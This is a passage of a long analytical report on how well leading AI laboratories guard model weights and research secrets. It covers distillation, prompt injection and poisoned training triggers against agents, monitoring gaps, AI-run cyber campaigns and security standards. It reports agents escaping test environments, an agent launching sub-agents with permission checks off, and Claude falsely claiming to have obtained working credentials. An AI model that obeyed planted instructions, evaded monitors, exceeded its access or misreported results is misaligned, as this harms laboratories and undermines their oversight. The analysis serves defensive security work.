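Other researchers also doubted the accusation. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that they saw no evidence for it and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Lambert agreed that Fable 5 had probably come too late to affect the model.

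Xia's timeline makes it very unlikely that Fable's answers account for most of K3's ability, but it does not rule out distillation, because a company can add new data near the end of training. People were already discussing Fable by June 16, when Xu (2026) published *Why Do (Some) Chinese AI Labs Distill?*, so Moonshot might also have had access before the date Xia gave. In September the three agencies repeated the claim that Moonshot had extracted a significant amount of Fable data for K3.

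### How much of China's progress does it explain?

CNAS gives several reasons to think distillation matters a great deal. The accused companies are skilled and face fierce competition, so they would be unlikely to have put so much effort into it if it did not help. China also has few companies that produce expert training data, so its developers may depend on American models for it. Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, has said that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". Xu, who visited most of China's leading laboratories in 2026, including the three that Anthropic accused, rejects the common idea that China has a data advantage in developing leading models.

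Distillation also saves chips. A company that had to generate 400 billion tokens of training data itself would need a strong model and the hardware to run it. If it buys the answers from an American provider, the provider supplies both. Lambert thinks this is a large part of the attraction for Chinese companies, which can often raise more money than they can spend on chips.

Toner nevertheless told the Senate that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers could follow American ones so quickly, and that Chinese scientists were "genuinely innovative". Lambert also doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese developers' post-training. He expects it to help most when a company enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics problems. A first set of good answers can then start the training, but a long process of filtering, further training and reinforcement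 learning follows.

Reinforcement learning is becoming a larger part of this process, and another company's model is less useful there. The student learns from the success or failure of its own attempts at each problem, and Lambert notes that these can't come from another model. Producing them takes most of the computing power. He concludes that distillation contributes less to a model's final performance than it used to. An American model could still grade the attempts, but he thinks its grades would be unreliable and the strongest models too expensive to use this way.

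A direct test would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the experiment would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute. Chinese models come closest to American ones in science and programming. Answers in these fields may be the easiest to copy, but a company short of chips would also be likely to concentrate its own research there.

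Even successful distillation mainly helps a company catch up. Epoch AI argues that a laboratory with less compute can overtake the leaders only if it improves its methods and data faster than they do, though catching up may put it in a better position to try. A distilled model usually stays behind the model it learned from, but there are exceptions. Lambert says Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of its larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet so well from Opus. But Anthropic had full access to both models and could use any method.

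Kratsios argued in April that distillation might not last as a strategy. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he expected the abilities of distilled models to become less secure as American developers got better at detecting distillation. A company that depends on a rival's answers has to start again whenever the rival cuts it off, whereas a thief can query a stolen copy indefinitely.

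### When the teacher does research

Automated research gives a company a new way to distill another model, which is to train its own agents on transcripts of that model's research sessions. These transcripts might be more valuable than answers to exam questions, because few records of research sessions are public.

Research transcripts would also be harder to use. To judge an agent's choice of experiment, the company may have to run that experiment, which takes chips and time. A student model that imitates the transcripts may learn what good research looks like, but it would need practice on real research problems to learn which ideas are promising.

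A rival can also use a released model directly for its research. The three agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write, analyse and improve its own internal software. MiniMax would have gained from this even if it had never trained a model on the results. Training on a model's answers and using the model directly both raise the rival's research uplift, which reduces what it would gain from theft.

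Neither practice works if the rival cannot query the model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it considered a model too powerful to release to the general public, which was a first according to *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (Forrest, 2026). A laboratory may also keep its best research model for its own use. A rival that wanted such a model's abilities would have to develop them itself or steal them.

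In the earlier example, a rival with an uplift of 2 gained 6 months of normal progress by stealing a model with an uplift of 3. Suppose part of the rival's uplift comes from the laboratory's released models. If the laboratory stops selling the strongest of them and the rival's uplift falls to 1.5, the rival would gain 9 months from the same theft. Without the released models, the rival may also take longer to catch up, which would increase the gain further. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how closing off access can slow a rival down but also give it a stronger reason to steal.

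Lambert suggests that a laboratory worried about distillation could offer a model only inside its own products, which would give customers less direct access without keeping the model secret. He doubted in February that any leading laboratory would soon stop selling direct access, because so much of its business depends on it. Laboratories may therefore keep selling strong models while reserving somewhat better ones for their own research, and distillation would still be useful for copying the models they sell.

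A thief could also combine the two approaches by stealing an internal model's transcripts and training a student on them. A million sessions of 20,000 tokens each would contain as much text as Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. At four bytes per token, they would take up about 80 gigabytes, roughly one-twentieth of the size of Kimi K3's weights, and the thief could send them over a one-gigabit connection in about 11 minutes. Hackers have already stolen a larger amount of AI training data. Toner told the Senate that in April 2026 they took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American laboratories. The thief would get only the abilities recorded in the transcripts and would still have to train a model, but would not need the internal model's weights or an account with the laboratory.

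## How do AI agents change the attack and the defence?

The transcripts in that last example come from agents working inside the laboratory, and those agents also give attackers a new way into it. Attackers have agents of their own too, which carried out most of the steps in some recent intrusions. These two changes are separate, so a laboratory that banned agents from its own network would still have to defend itself against agents from outside.

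### Agents inside the laboratory

A research agent needs much the same access as the researcher who assigns its work. It logs in to the laboratory's systems, reads code, starts experiments and writes notes on the results. An agent is more useful when it can read more, so a laboratory has a reason to let it read everything.

An AI agent can undermine compartmentalization if it has broader access than the people who use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how this could happen with a coding assistant that can search an organisation's whole codebase, including projects most of its users aren't allowed to open. A researcher asks for help with a training script, and the assistant completes it with a technique from another team's private project. This requires no stolen password, because the storage system checks the assistant's permissions instead of the researcher's.

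An attacker can exploit the same gap deliberately. Suppose a laboratory divides its secrets evenly among ten teams, and each researcher can open only their own team's files. An attacker who takes over one researcher's account gets a tenth of the secrets. But if that researcher's AI assistant can read all ten teams' files, the attacker can ask it about the other nine.

One remedy is to give an agent only the permissions of the person it works for. This doesn't help if the laboratory has trained the model on the secret files, because any user could then ask it about them. The ISL2 benchmark therefore calls for a review before such training and for keeping the resulting model inside the same security boundary as the files. A laboratory that applied this rule strictly would need to train a separate model for each compartment, and no model could connect the work of two teams. Notes that agents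 keep between sessions raise the same problem. If an agent records lessons from three compartments in one file, anyone who opens the file learns something about all three.

An agent under an attacker's control is much like a recruited employee. It has valid credentials and reads files all day, so its activity looks normal. If it already works with the weights, it can skip the first two stages of the theft described earlier, as a human insider can. An agent has no debts or grievances to exploit, but an attacker may be able to deceive it with a few lines of text, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on thousands. If a laboratory's agents obey planted text, even an amateur could gain an insider's access.

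### How an attacker could turn an agent

The method that takes the fewest resources is prompt injection, hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or a code comment. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite CamoLeak, a flaw researchers demonstrated in GitHub's Copilot Chat in 2025. It let an attacker use prompt injection to extract source code and secrets, including access keys for Amazon's cloud service, from other people's private projects.

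Criminals have since used prompt injection against AI companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking actor, GTG-50020, that planted instructions in an AI vendor's automated system for evaluating models. This exposed the system's credentials, including the vendor's keys to several providers' models. The actor then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, and it tried more than a dozen ways to get it, all of which failed. Access would have been worth less than a copy of the weights, but the case shows that criminals already try to reach a laboratory's internal models through companies connected to it.

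An attacker could also poison an agent's training data so that it leaks secrets when it encounters a trigger. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The researchers controlled the training, though, so the experiment doesn't show that an outsider could plant such a trigger.

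Tools may be easier to poison than models. An agent that installs a compromised package exposes everything it can reach, and it may install far more packages in a day than a person would. The ISL3 benchmark calls for a separate environment for downloading unfamiliar code, and ISL4 bans coding assistants that send code to an outside company.

Many of RAND's other measures work only on people. An agent cannot sign a confidentiality agreement, report a new relationship or take a compulsory holiday while a colleague checks its work. Others also work well on agents, such as privileges that expire when a task ends and software that learns each account's normal activity. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their workshop in May 2025, when agents did much less of the research, so they may have underrated the exposure that agents create.

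### Agents working for the attacker

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

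The operators chose the targets and told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms. They split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude mapped the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested stolen credentials. The operators' main role was to decide when to move to the next stage. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

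If AI does 80–90% of the work and people do the rest at their usual speed, each operator can do five to ten times as much. A criminal group of ten, the size RAND assumes for OC3, could then do the work of 50 to 100 people, which approaches the staff of an OC4 operation. It would still lack a state's other advantages.

The group relied mostly on freely available security tools, so AI added labour and coordination more than new techniques. Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results.

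Claude searched one technology company's databases from the inside, picked out proprietary information and sorted it by its value as intelligence. This ability is particularly relevant to research secrets. A thief who copied years of a laboratory's internal messages would once have needed experts to find the one useful recipe among them, but an agent can read them all.

By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that criminals and political activists, as well as spies, used similar methods. AI carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the operations in its new report.

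| Operators | What AI did | Targets and results |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies (GTG-20006) | Ran phishing, executed commands in victims' networks, rebuilt malware | More than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe; mail from at least eight |
| Chinese-speaking group (GTG-10007) | Searched for software flaws and scouted targets around the clock | About 50 organisations; an education company and a retailer breached |
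| Affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Nearly all the work in one operation | Data of about 200 customers of one software supplier |
| Russian-speaking criminal (GTG-50020) | Scouted and attacked targets in parallel | About 30 AI companies; keys stolen, no unreleased model reached |

Anthropic's findings on GTG-20006 fit public reports linking it to Midnight Blizzard, the group behind the SolarWinds hack. GTG-20006's AI agents tested its malware against security products and rewrote whatever was detected until the products missed it. Learning to recognise a tool used to gain defenders some time, because the attackers had to build a new one, but automation shortens that delay.

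GTG-10007, whose operators included two undergraduates, used agents to reverse-engineer the software of network devices and look for unknown flaws. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though Anthropic does not establish how many would work in a real attack. RAND expected the high price of zero-days to keep them away from amateurs, but that barrier may be weaker than it was in 2024.

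Anthropic chose these cases as the most notable, and it can see only the use of its own models, so it would miss an attacker who ran an open-weight model privately. The attackers it caught used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no use of the stronger Fable and Mythos models for cyberattacks. Anthropic reports that GTG-50020 and the ShinyHunters affiliates stole keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems. The campaigns are therefore good evidence about attacks on ordinary companies and AI suppliers, but weak evidence about what a leading laboratory could withstand.

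### Tests against stronger defences

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models can hack by testing them on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that a model had for the first time completed a range representing a small, weakly defended network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved its hardest range, Zero Energy, in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy has stronger security controls than the earlier range and no planted way in.

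| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and its chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. At $168 a run, an amateur with the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for OC1 could pay for five attempts.

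That amateur could not get the same performance just by buying access, because AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, and public users cannot switch them off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The model succeeded in all twelve runs, which shows that it is reliable on this network but not that it would succeed on others.

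The missing security team matters a great deal because a laboratory can stop an intruder it notices. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded in all the individual challenges on attacking networks and exploiting flaws, but in only 52% of those on avoiding detection, compared with 51% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

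Suppose, for illustration, that an AI attacker has a 52% chance of going unnoticed at each of the five stages of a weight theft. It would have a 0.52⁵, or about 4%, chance of finishing unnoticed. If failures didn't stop it from trying again, it would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 18 attempts. Being able to retry easily therefore helps an attacker only if the failures don't alert the laboratory, or if nobody acts on the alerts.

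Some barriers also work about equally well however skilled the attacker is. A hardware limit on outgoing data slows an AI as much as a person, unless the AI finds a flaw in the device or a way around it. Such a limit does little to protect research secrets, so better AI hackers may threaten the secrets sooner than well-guarded weights.

### What the defender gains

Agents can reduce the number of people who need access to the systems that hold the weights. If they took over routine work there, a laboratory might need ten trusted people instead of fifty. In Nevo's example, that would raise the chance that nobody leaks the file from 36% to 82%. The gain is smaller if an attacker can hijack the agents, and someone still has to control them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company has cut the number of human and automated accounts with standing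 access to systems containing weights. It presents this as part of a general security drive, so the cut is not evidence that agents have replaced trusted staff.

A laboratory can also give an agent only the files a task requires and delete its memory afterwards, whereas a departing researcher still remembers what they learned and can take it to a competitor.

A laboratory can monitor agents much more completely than people. An agent acts through software, so the laboratory can record every file it opens and every command it runs. A second model can then review the record or block an action. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic introduced a system that does this when a model being tested tries to break out of its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The company also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most internal use of its leading models as agents. Isolated test environments,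 monitoring and limits on outgoing traffic also help protect against a separate threat, a model copying its own weights out of the laboratory.

Recording every agent's actions is easier than reviewing them well. If 10,000 agents each took 1,000 actions a day and the monitor wrongly flagged one action in 10,000, the security team would get 1,000 false alarms daily. Tired reviewers may start to dismiss real alerts. Something similar happened in another part of Anthropic's work, where staff wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training tasks. An attacker's hidden instruction might also deceive both the agent and the monitor, especially if they run on the same model.

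Coverage can also have gaps. Anthropic admits that its effort overlooked evaluations, particularly those run by outside partners. For most evaluations, it reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. In July it disclosed three incidents in which models under test reached real computer systems because a partner had left internet access open by mistake. Such partners work with unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, so they are an obvious target for anyone with the same aims as GTG-50020.

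The third gain is speed in finding flaws. A laboratory can set its best model to attack its own network and repair the flaws it finds, as Anthropic does with the isolated environments where it trains and tests models. The laboratory already has its source code and network plans, which an outside attacker would first have to steal or work out. It can fix its own code immediately but has to wait for suppliers to fix theirs. Once a supplier publishes a fix, attackers can study the change to find the flaw, and Anthropic reports that some race to exploit it before customers update.

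### Do attackers or defenders gain first?

An attacker needs only one way in, so a defender has to protect everything. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a CNAS study, defenders may become unable to afford the best AI for all their systems while attackers can still afford to use it against one. If a laboratory has 500 systems and a thorough test of each costs $168, testing them all every day would cost about $31 million a year, which a leading laboratory could pay. If a state-of-the-art test cost $10,000, daily testing would cost $1.8 billion a year, while the attacker could still try one system for $10,000.

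Attackers can also adopt AI without worrying about breaking anything, while a company has to test a repair before installing it or it may interrupt its own work. The criminals in Anthropic's report went from one stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, and few security teams could reliably investigate and respond in that time. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency, issued advice to all organisations titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

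The opposing argument is that leading laboratories have better models than almost anyone who might attack them. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the gap had stayed about the same. On three new cyber ranges, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November, matched Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, though neither completed the hardest range. If a laboratory also uses a model for two months before releasing it, it has about six to nine months before anyone can download an equivalent, and it can use that time to find and fix the flaws that such a model can discover.

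That lead helps only if the laboratory spends the time and computing power on defence. It is also smaller against a state, which may have access to a domestic laboratory's unreleased models or may trick a closed model into helping, as the group Anthropic caught in 2025 did. The lead does little against a bribed engineer or a hidden microphone.

The evidence fits both arguments, but for different targets. Attackers with AI are already breaking into ordinary companies, including many of the suppliers that laboratories depend on, which have neither unreleased models nor large security teams. A leading laboratory is better placed to stay ahead of attackers on its own systems, at least in protecting the weights, which it can keep in a few closely watched places. No one has yet publicly tested the best AI attackers against a laboratory's real defences with its security team at work.

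A successful theft could also remove the defender's advantage. A thief who stole an internal model's weights could attack the same laboratory again with a model as good as the one the laboratory was using to defend itself.

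## How well are the laboratories protected, and what would stronger protection cost?

There is no public test of a laboratory's real defences, so outsiders judge them from company documents, known incidents and experts' estimates. This evidence suggests that the leading American laboratories can stop many criminals, but probably not a leading state or an employee who works with the weights. Protection against states would take years to build and would slow research.

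### What Anthropic says it can stop

Anthropic calls its current security standard for its strongest models AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to the company's February 2026 *Risk Report*, the standard aims to protect model weights against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, political hackers and corporate spies. It does not aim to stop state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or "sophisticated insiders".

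Anthropic applies the last term to anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Even a researcher with no hacking skills would count. ASL-3 therefore doesn't guarantee protection against the employees who are best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic lists ten main controls. Limits on outgoing data and on where cloud systems can store model weights make the weights harder to move. A second employee must approve access to them. Staff log in with physical security keys from approved devices, and users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour. The systems reject sensitive commands from unapproved network locations, even if the sender has a valid password. Employees' computers run only approved software. Anthropic also separates its more sensitive networks from the rest and monitors its logs centrally for unusual activity.

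RAND's SL3 requires protection against both criminal syndicates and insiders. Anthropic claims protection against most criminal syndicates but only some insiders, so by its own description it is a little below SL3. Lisa Thiergart, a security researcher working on standards for AI laboratories, has roughly placed the leading laboratories between SL2 and SL3, though neither placement is based on an audit.

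Anthropic's next Risk Report, published in August 2026, lists the same ten controls. The public version redacts its caveats about six of them and does not identify the six, according to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February list had only one marked redaction. Anthropic says no leading developer can yet stop sophisticated insiders or governments that use new chains of zero-days.

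It also expects protection to become harder, because new data centres belong to several providers, some with weaker security than others, and models are improving faster than defences. Anthropic adds that stricter customer checks and protection against distillation make stealing weights more attractive by comparison.

The August report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally and describes as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, wrote that the theft of Model 2 would be "extremely bad" and criticised the company for still excluding state attackers from its security standard. Such a standard may still make theft harder for states, because measures such as a limit on outgoing data slow any thief.

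### Where the defences have failed

In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain an access key for several models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about the breach and says that nobody accessed any weights. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes what appears to be the same breach, along with two mistakes from March, when Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview through a badly configured website system and published the source code of Claude Code.

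These incidents suggest that information about a model and access to it are harder to control than the weight file, especially when outside companies are involved, but none of them is evidence that a thief could take the weights. The response in April was quick, but it came after two weeks of access, so the delay in detecting the breach mattered much more than the delay in closing it.

Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents had gaps too. One employee, whose AI use the company did not record, gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Following old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic discovered these agents when one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company thinks the agent made an honest mistake, but has no record to confirm this. It has since added controls that would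 very likely have blocked the agents, though its monitoring still does not cover every employee or all activity on such machines.

Where Anthropic does monitor, it often checks only a sample. One monitor covers 25% of important actions by common coding agents but only 0.2% of another category of internal traffic. If the samples are random, an attacker who made 100 suspicious requests in that category would have an 18% chance of having at least one checked, rising to 86% with 1,000 requests. The monitor would still have to flag it. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system in February and March found several new weaknesses, and Anthropic had fixed only some of them by August.

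These are some of the most specific public facts about any laboratory's security, and they come mainly from Anthropic's own disclosures. Anthropic's record may therefore look worse than that of a company that discloses less.

### OpenAI's rules and the Astra pause

OpenAI bases its security rules on its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. A model that reaches the framework's "Critical" level of risk needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. At the lower "High" level, the company must meet a set of security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical reading of the document, points out that a model can trigger these controls by being good at AI research. A model reaches the High level in this area if it helps every researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. OpenAI had not yet specified what it would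 do at the Critical level.

In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older document remains the foundation.

OpenAI had to work out some of the missing rules in August, when an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test of its hacking abilities. It responded with stronger encryption and protection for weights, tighter limits on network access, and more isolated test environments. It also paused any internal work on its Astra model that did not meet the new requirements. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began preparing another version of the framework.

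The immediate danger in this case was a model escaping rather than an intruder breaking in, but many of the same controls help against both. The episode shows that a leading laboratory will interrupt expensive work for security, at least after a serious incident, but not that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, promised stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous. It described the standards for existing and near-future models in detail but left those for more capable models mostly undefined.

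| Date | Change to Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Publishes plans for ASL-3, including several clearance levels for staff, fake weights to trap intruders, and sweeps for hidden microphones |
| March 2025 | Separates two thresholds for AI research: automating entry-level work and dramatically accelerating progress |
| May 14, 2025 | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by states from the ASL-3 security standard |
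| May 22, 2025 | Activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| February 2026 | Separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |

The May 14 change was a single footnote. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's record of policy changes. Anthropic called the revision minor, but it meant the standard no longer covered a large group of possible thieves, eight days before the company had to meet it.

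In February 2026 Anthropic gave several reasons for the broader rewrite. Inconclusive tests had made it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less about AI safety than the company had hoped. And one company might not be able to achieve some of the strongest protections alone. For example, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher standards so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

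Anthropic now recommends that every developer prevent weight theft from significantly increasing the risk of a catastrophe, even if malicious insiders have extensive access. This is much stricter than ASL-3. Anthropic says in its new policy that it cannot commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. The company publishes its own plans in a roadmap whose goals "are not hard commitments".

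In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objected that the company now had "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releasing models. He accepted flexible goals in principle but thought some firm limits should accompany them. His criticism has force because a promise that a company can revise when it becomes inconvenient gives outsiders little assurance. But leaving a promise to reach SL5 in the policy would not have protected the weights either, because nobody knew how to fulfil it.

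The roadmap at least lets outsiders compare goals with results. In April, Anthropic planned to finish a first study of extremely secure working conditions by May 15. In May it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much isolation would slow its work. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but had done little on the physical security to go with them.

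In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to complete a broad set of security improvements by July 2027. It also says that its models could plausibly automate the work of large, top-level research teams as early as the start of 2027. If both estimates are right, the models may be able to do this work before the security improvements are complete.

### A forecast from 2025

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research within about two years and China steals a leading American model. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) explains the scenario's assumptions about espionage and adapts RAND's scale by giving each level a measurable goal. A laboratory meets a level for weights if it has a 95% chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing them in an attempt lasting less than two months. For research secrets, it must have the same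 chance of losing no more than 1 kilobyte of the most useful 10 kilobytes from the past month.

Dean thought that OpenAI and Anthropic were at level 2 for weights at the end of 2024, partly because he assumed that about 1,000 of their employees worked with the weights. Google might have been at level 3. He expected secrets to be much harder to protect, and guessed that someone might be able to steal important ones by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000.

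He also estimated how many people with broad access to secrets were leaking them to a rival state, whether as spies or under pressure. He started with 0.5% of staff at the leading American company, which he considered roughly consistent with the Manhattan Project, and raised this to 1% for 2026. He expected the company to have 2,000 employees with broad access that year, which would mean 20 leakers.

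Even with a much smaller staff of 200, the chance of at least one leaker would be 63% at a rate of 0.5% and 87% at a rate of 1%. These rates are guesses, and a wartime project in the 1940s is a weak guide to a company that hires from all over the world.

Dean drew on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. He reports strong agreement that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030, and that a company would probably need government help to reach SL5. He also reports some agreement that reaching SL5 would take more than six months even if the government made it a top priority. Attendees may worry about theft more than other experts do, and few are likely to have seen every laboratory's defences.

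| What Dean expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American laboratories reach level 3 for weights during 2026 | Anthropic limits outgoing data but still excludes many insiders |
| Office and staff security changes little through 2026 | OpenAI found a hidden recorder in a meeting room; the public evidence on general practice is thin |
| China keeps research fairly open until 2027 | Chinese companies still publish weights, but the authorities restrict travel by leading specialists |
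| China begins merging its AI companies into one project in mid-2026 | The leading companies still release competing models, with no public sign of a merger |
| China steals an American model in early 2027 | The date has not arrived |

The forecast correctly predicted that insiders would keep American companies from fully reaching level 3, but it expected the companies to overcome the problem sooner. It seems to have underestimated how early Beijing would worry about losing its researchers. Its most important prediction was a successful theft, which might not become public even if it happened.

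### What would it take to stop a state from stealing weights?

RAND's SL5 goes further than the data limits and device bans of SL4. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of specialists founded in March 2025, has begun to turn it into detailed requirements. The group wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), but they and their employers do not necessarily endorse it.

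The draft's design is intended mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research. Such a laboratory would work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the most sensitive models and the machines that train and run them. Every program would have to be tested and digitally signed before it could run in an enclave, so researchers could not write and run code there as they went along. To run an experiment, a model would send the code to separate machines outside the enclave but still on the isolated network.

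Each enclave would sit in a single building. A hardware device would limit how much data could leave, and staff would carry anything larger on encrypted drives. Companies that train one model across several sites would have to change how they work, perhaps by moving updates between sites once a day. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure this would be practical.

The buildings would resemble the secure rooms in which American agencies handle intelligence, with soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals, no wireless devices and normally no windows. Pairs of interlocking doors would stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Only people with the highest of five clearance levels could enter unescorted, and at least two of them would always have to be present. The company would interview candidates for that clearance and their references, monitor them closely and restrict what they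 did after leaving.

The standard also calls for chips that protect a model even if an attacker controls the computer around them. Current chips fall short. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, some of this protection depends on a separate processor, and the manufacturer does not promise that the protection will withstand physical attacks. New features take years to develop, so a laboratory that wants them by 2028 has to persuade its suppliers early to build them. The laboratory would also inspect hardware for tampering and use encryption devices from two suppliers, so that one compromised supplier could not expose everything.

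Some requirements have no known solution. For example, all incoming data would have to pass through a separate area, where software and people would check it for hidden instructions or poisoned training examples. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the best current methods cannot reliably detect such material when a skilled attacker has planted it. They also doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough, or whether encryption can secure a long-distance connection against a leading state.

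### What would it take to protect research secrets?

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed their benchmarks for secrets to supplement the protection of weights. A laboratory could choose different levels for the two, such as SL4 for weights and ISL2 for secrets, if it thought spies were more likely to go after the weights.

| Level | Examples of added measures | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
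| ISL1 | Software that detects intruders on important devices, private test versions of AI models | Very small |
| ISL2 | Encrypted disks, sharing within the relevant team, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments, labelled documents, no personal devices or removable drives for AI research, software that looks for unusual behaviour | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Isolated networks, two-person access, soundproof and shielded rooms, travel rules, searches on leaving | Large |
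| ISL5 | Work only at approved sites, vetted staff, separate suppliers for each compartment, possibly housing on site | Very large |

At ISL3, the laboratory assigns projects to compartments, and its computers enforce the boundaries. At ISL4, each compartment also has its own encryption, so even an administrator in one compartment cannot read the files in another. At ISL5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

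These levels also regulate employees' conversations and private lives. Employees at ISL4 would have to report certain relationships, follow strict rules for foreign travel and submit publications for review. They could work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The laboratory might give different employees slightly different false information so it could trace a leak to its source. At ISL5, researchers could discuss protected work only in approved places and could do none of it remotely.

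The experts agreed about ISL1 and ISL2, and about the need for compartments and better protection against insiders. They disagreed about the measures that would disrupt work the most. Both sides generally accepted that these measures would improve security but seriously disrupt work, and they differed on whether protecting a particular secret was worth it.

### Could any laboratory hold out for two years?

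Some security experts doubt that a company can protect any file it uses every day from a leading state for two years. People and machines need constant access to the file, and the attacker can keep trying. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls protecting weights from the strongest attackers one of AI security's hardest problems.

A laboratory meets Dean's highest level if it has a 95% chance of defeating a top-priority operation over two months, but its chance would be lower over a longer period. If a state made a new attempt every two months for two years and the attempts were independent, the laboratory's chance of defeating all twelve would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. To have a 90% chance of lasting two years, it would need about a 99.1% chance in each two-month period. Real attempts would not be independent, because the laboratory might learn from each one and an unnoticed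 weakness could let the attacker in every time.

The best argument on the other side is the hardware limit on outgoing data, because it works even if the laboratory never notices the thief. A model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes. To make its removal over the network take two years, an enclave could send out no more than:

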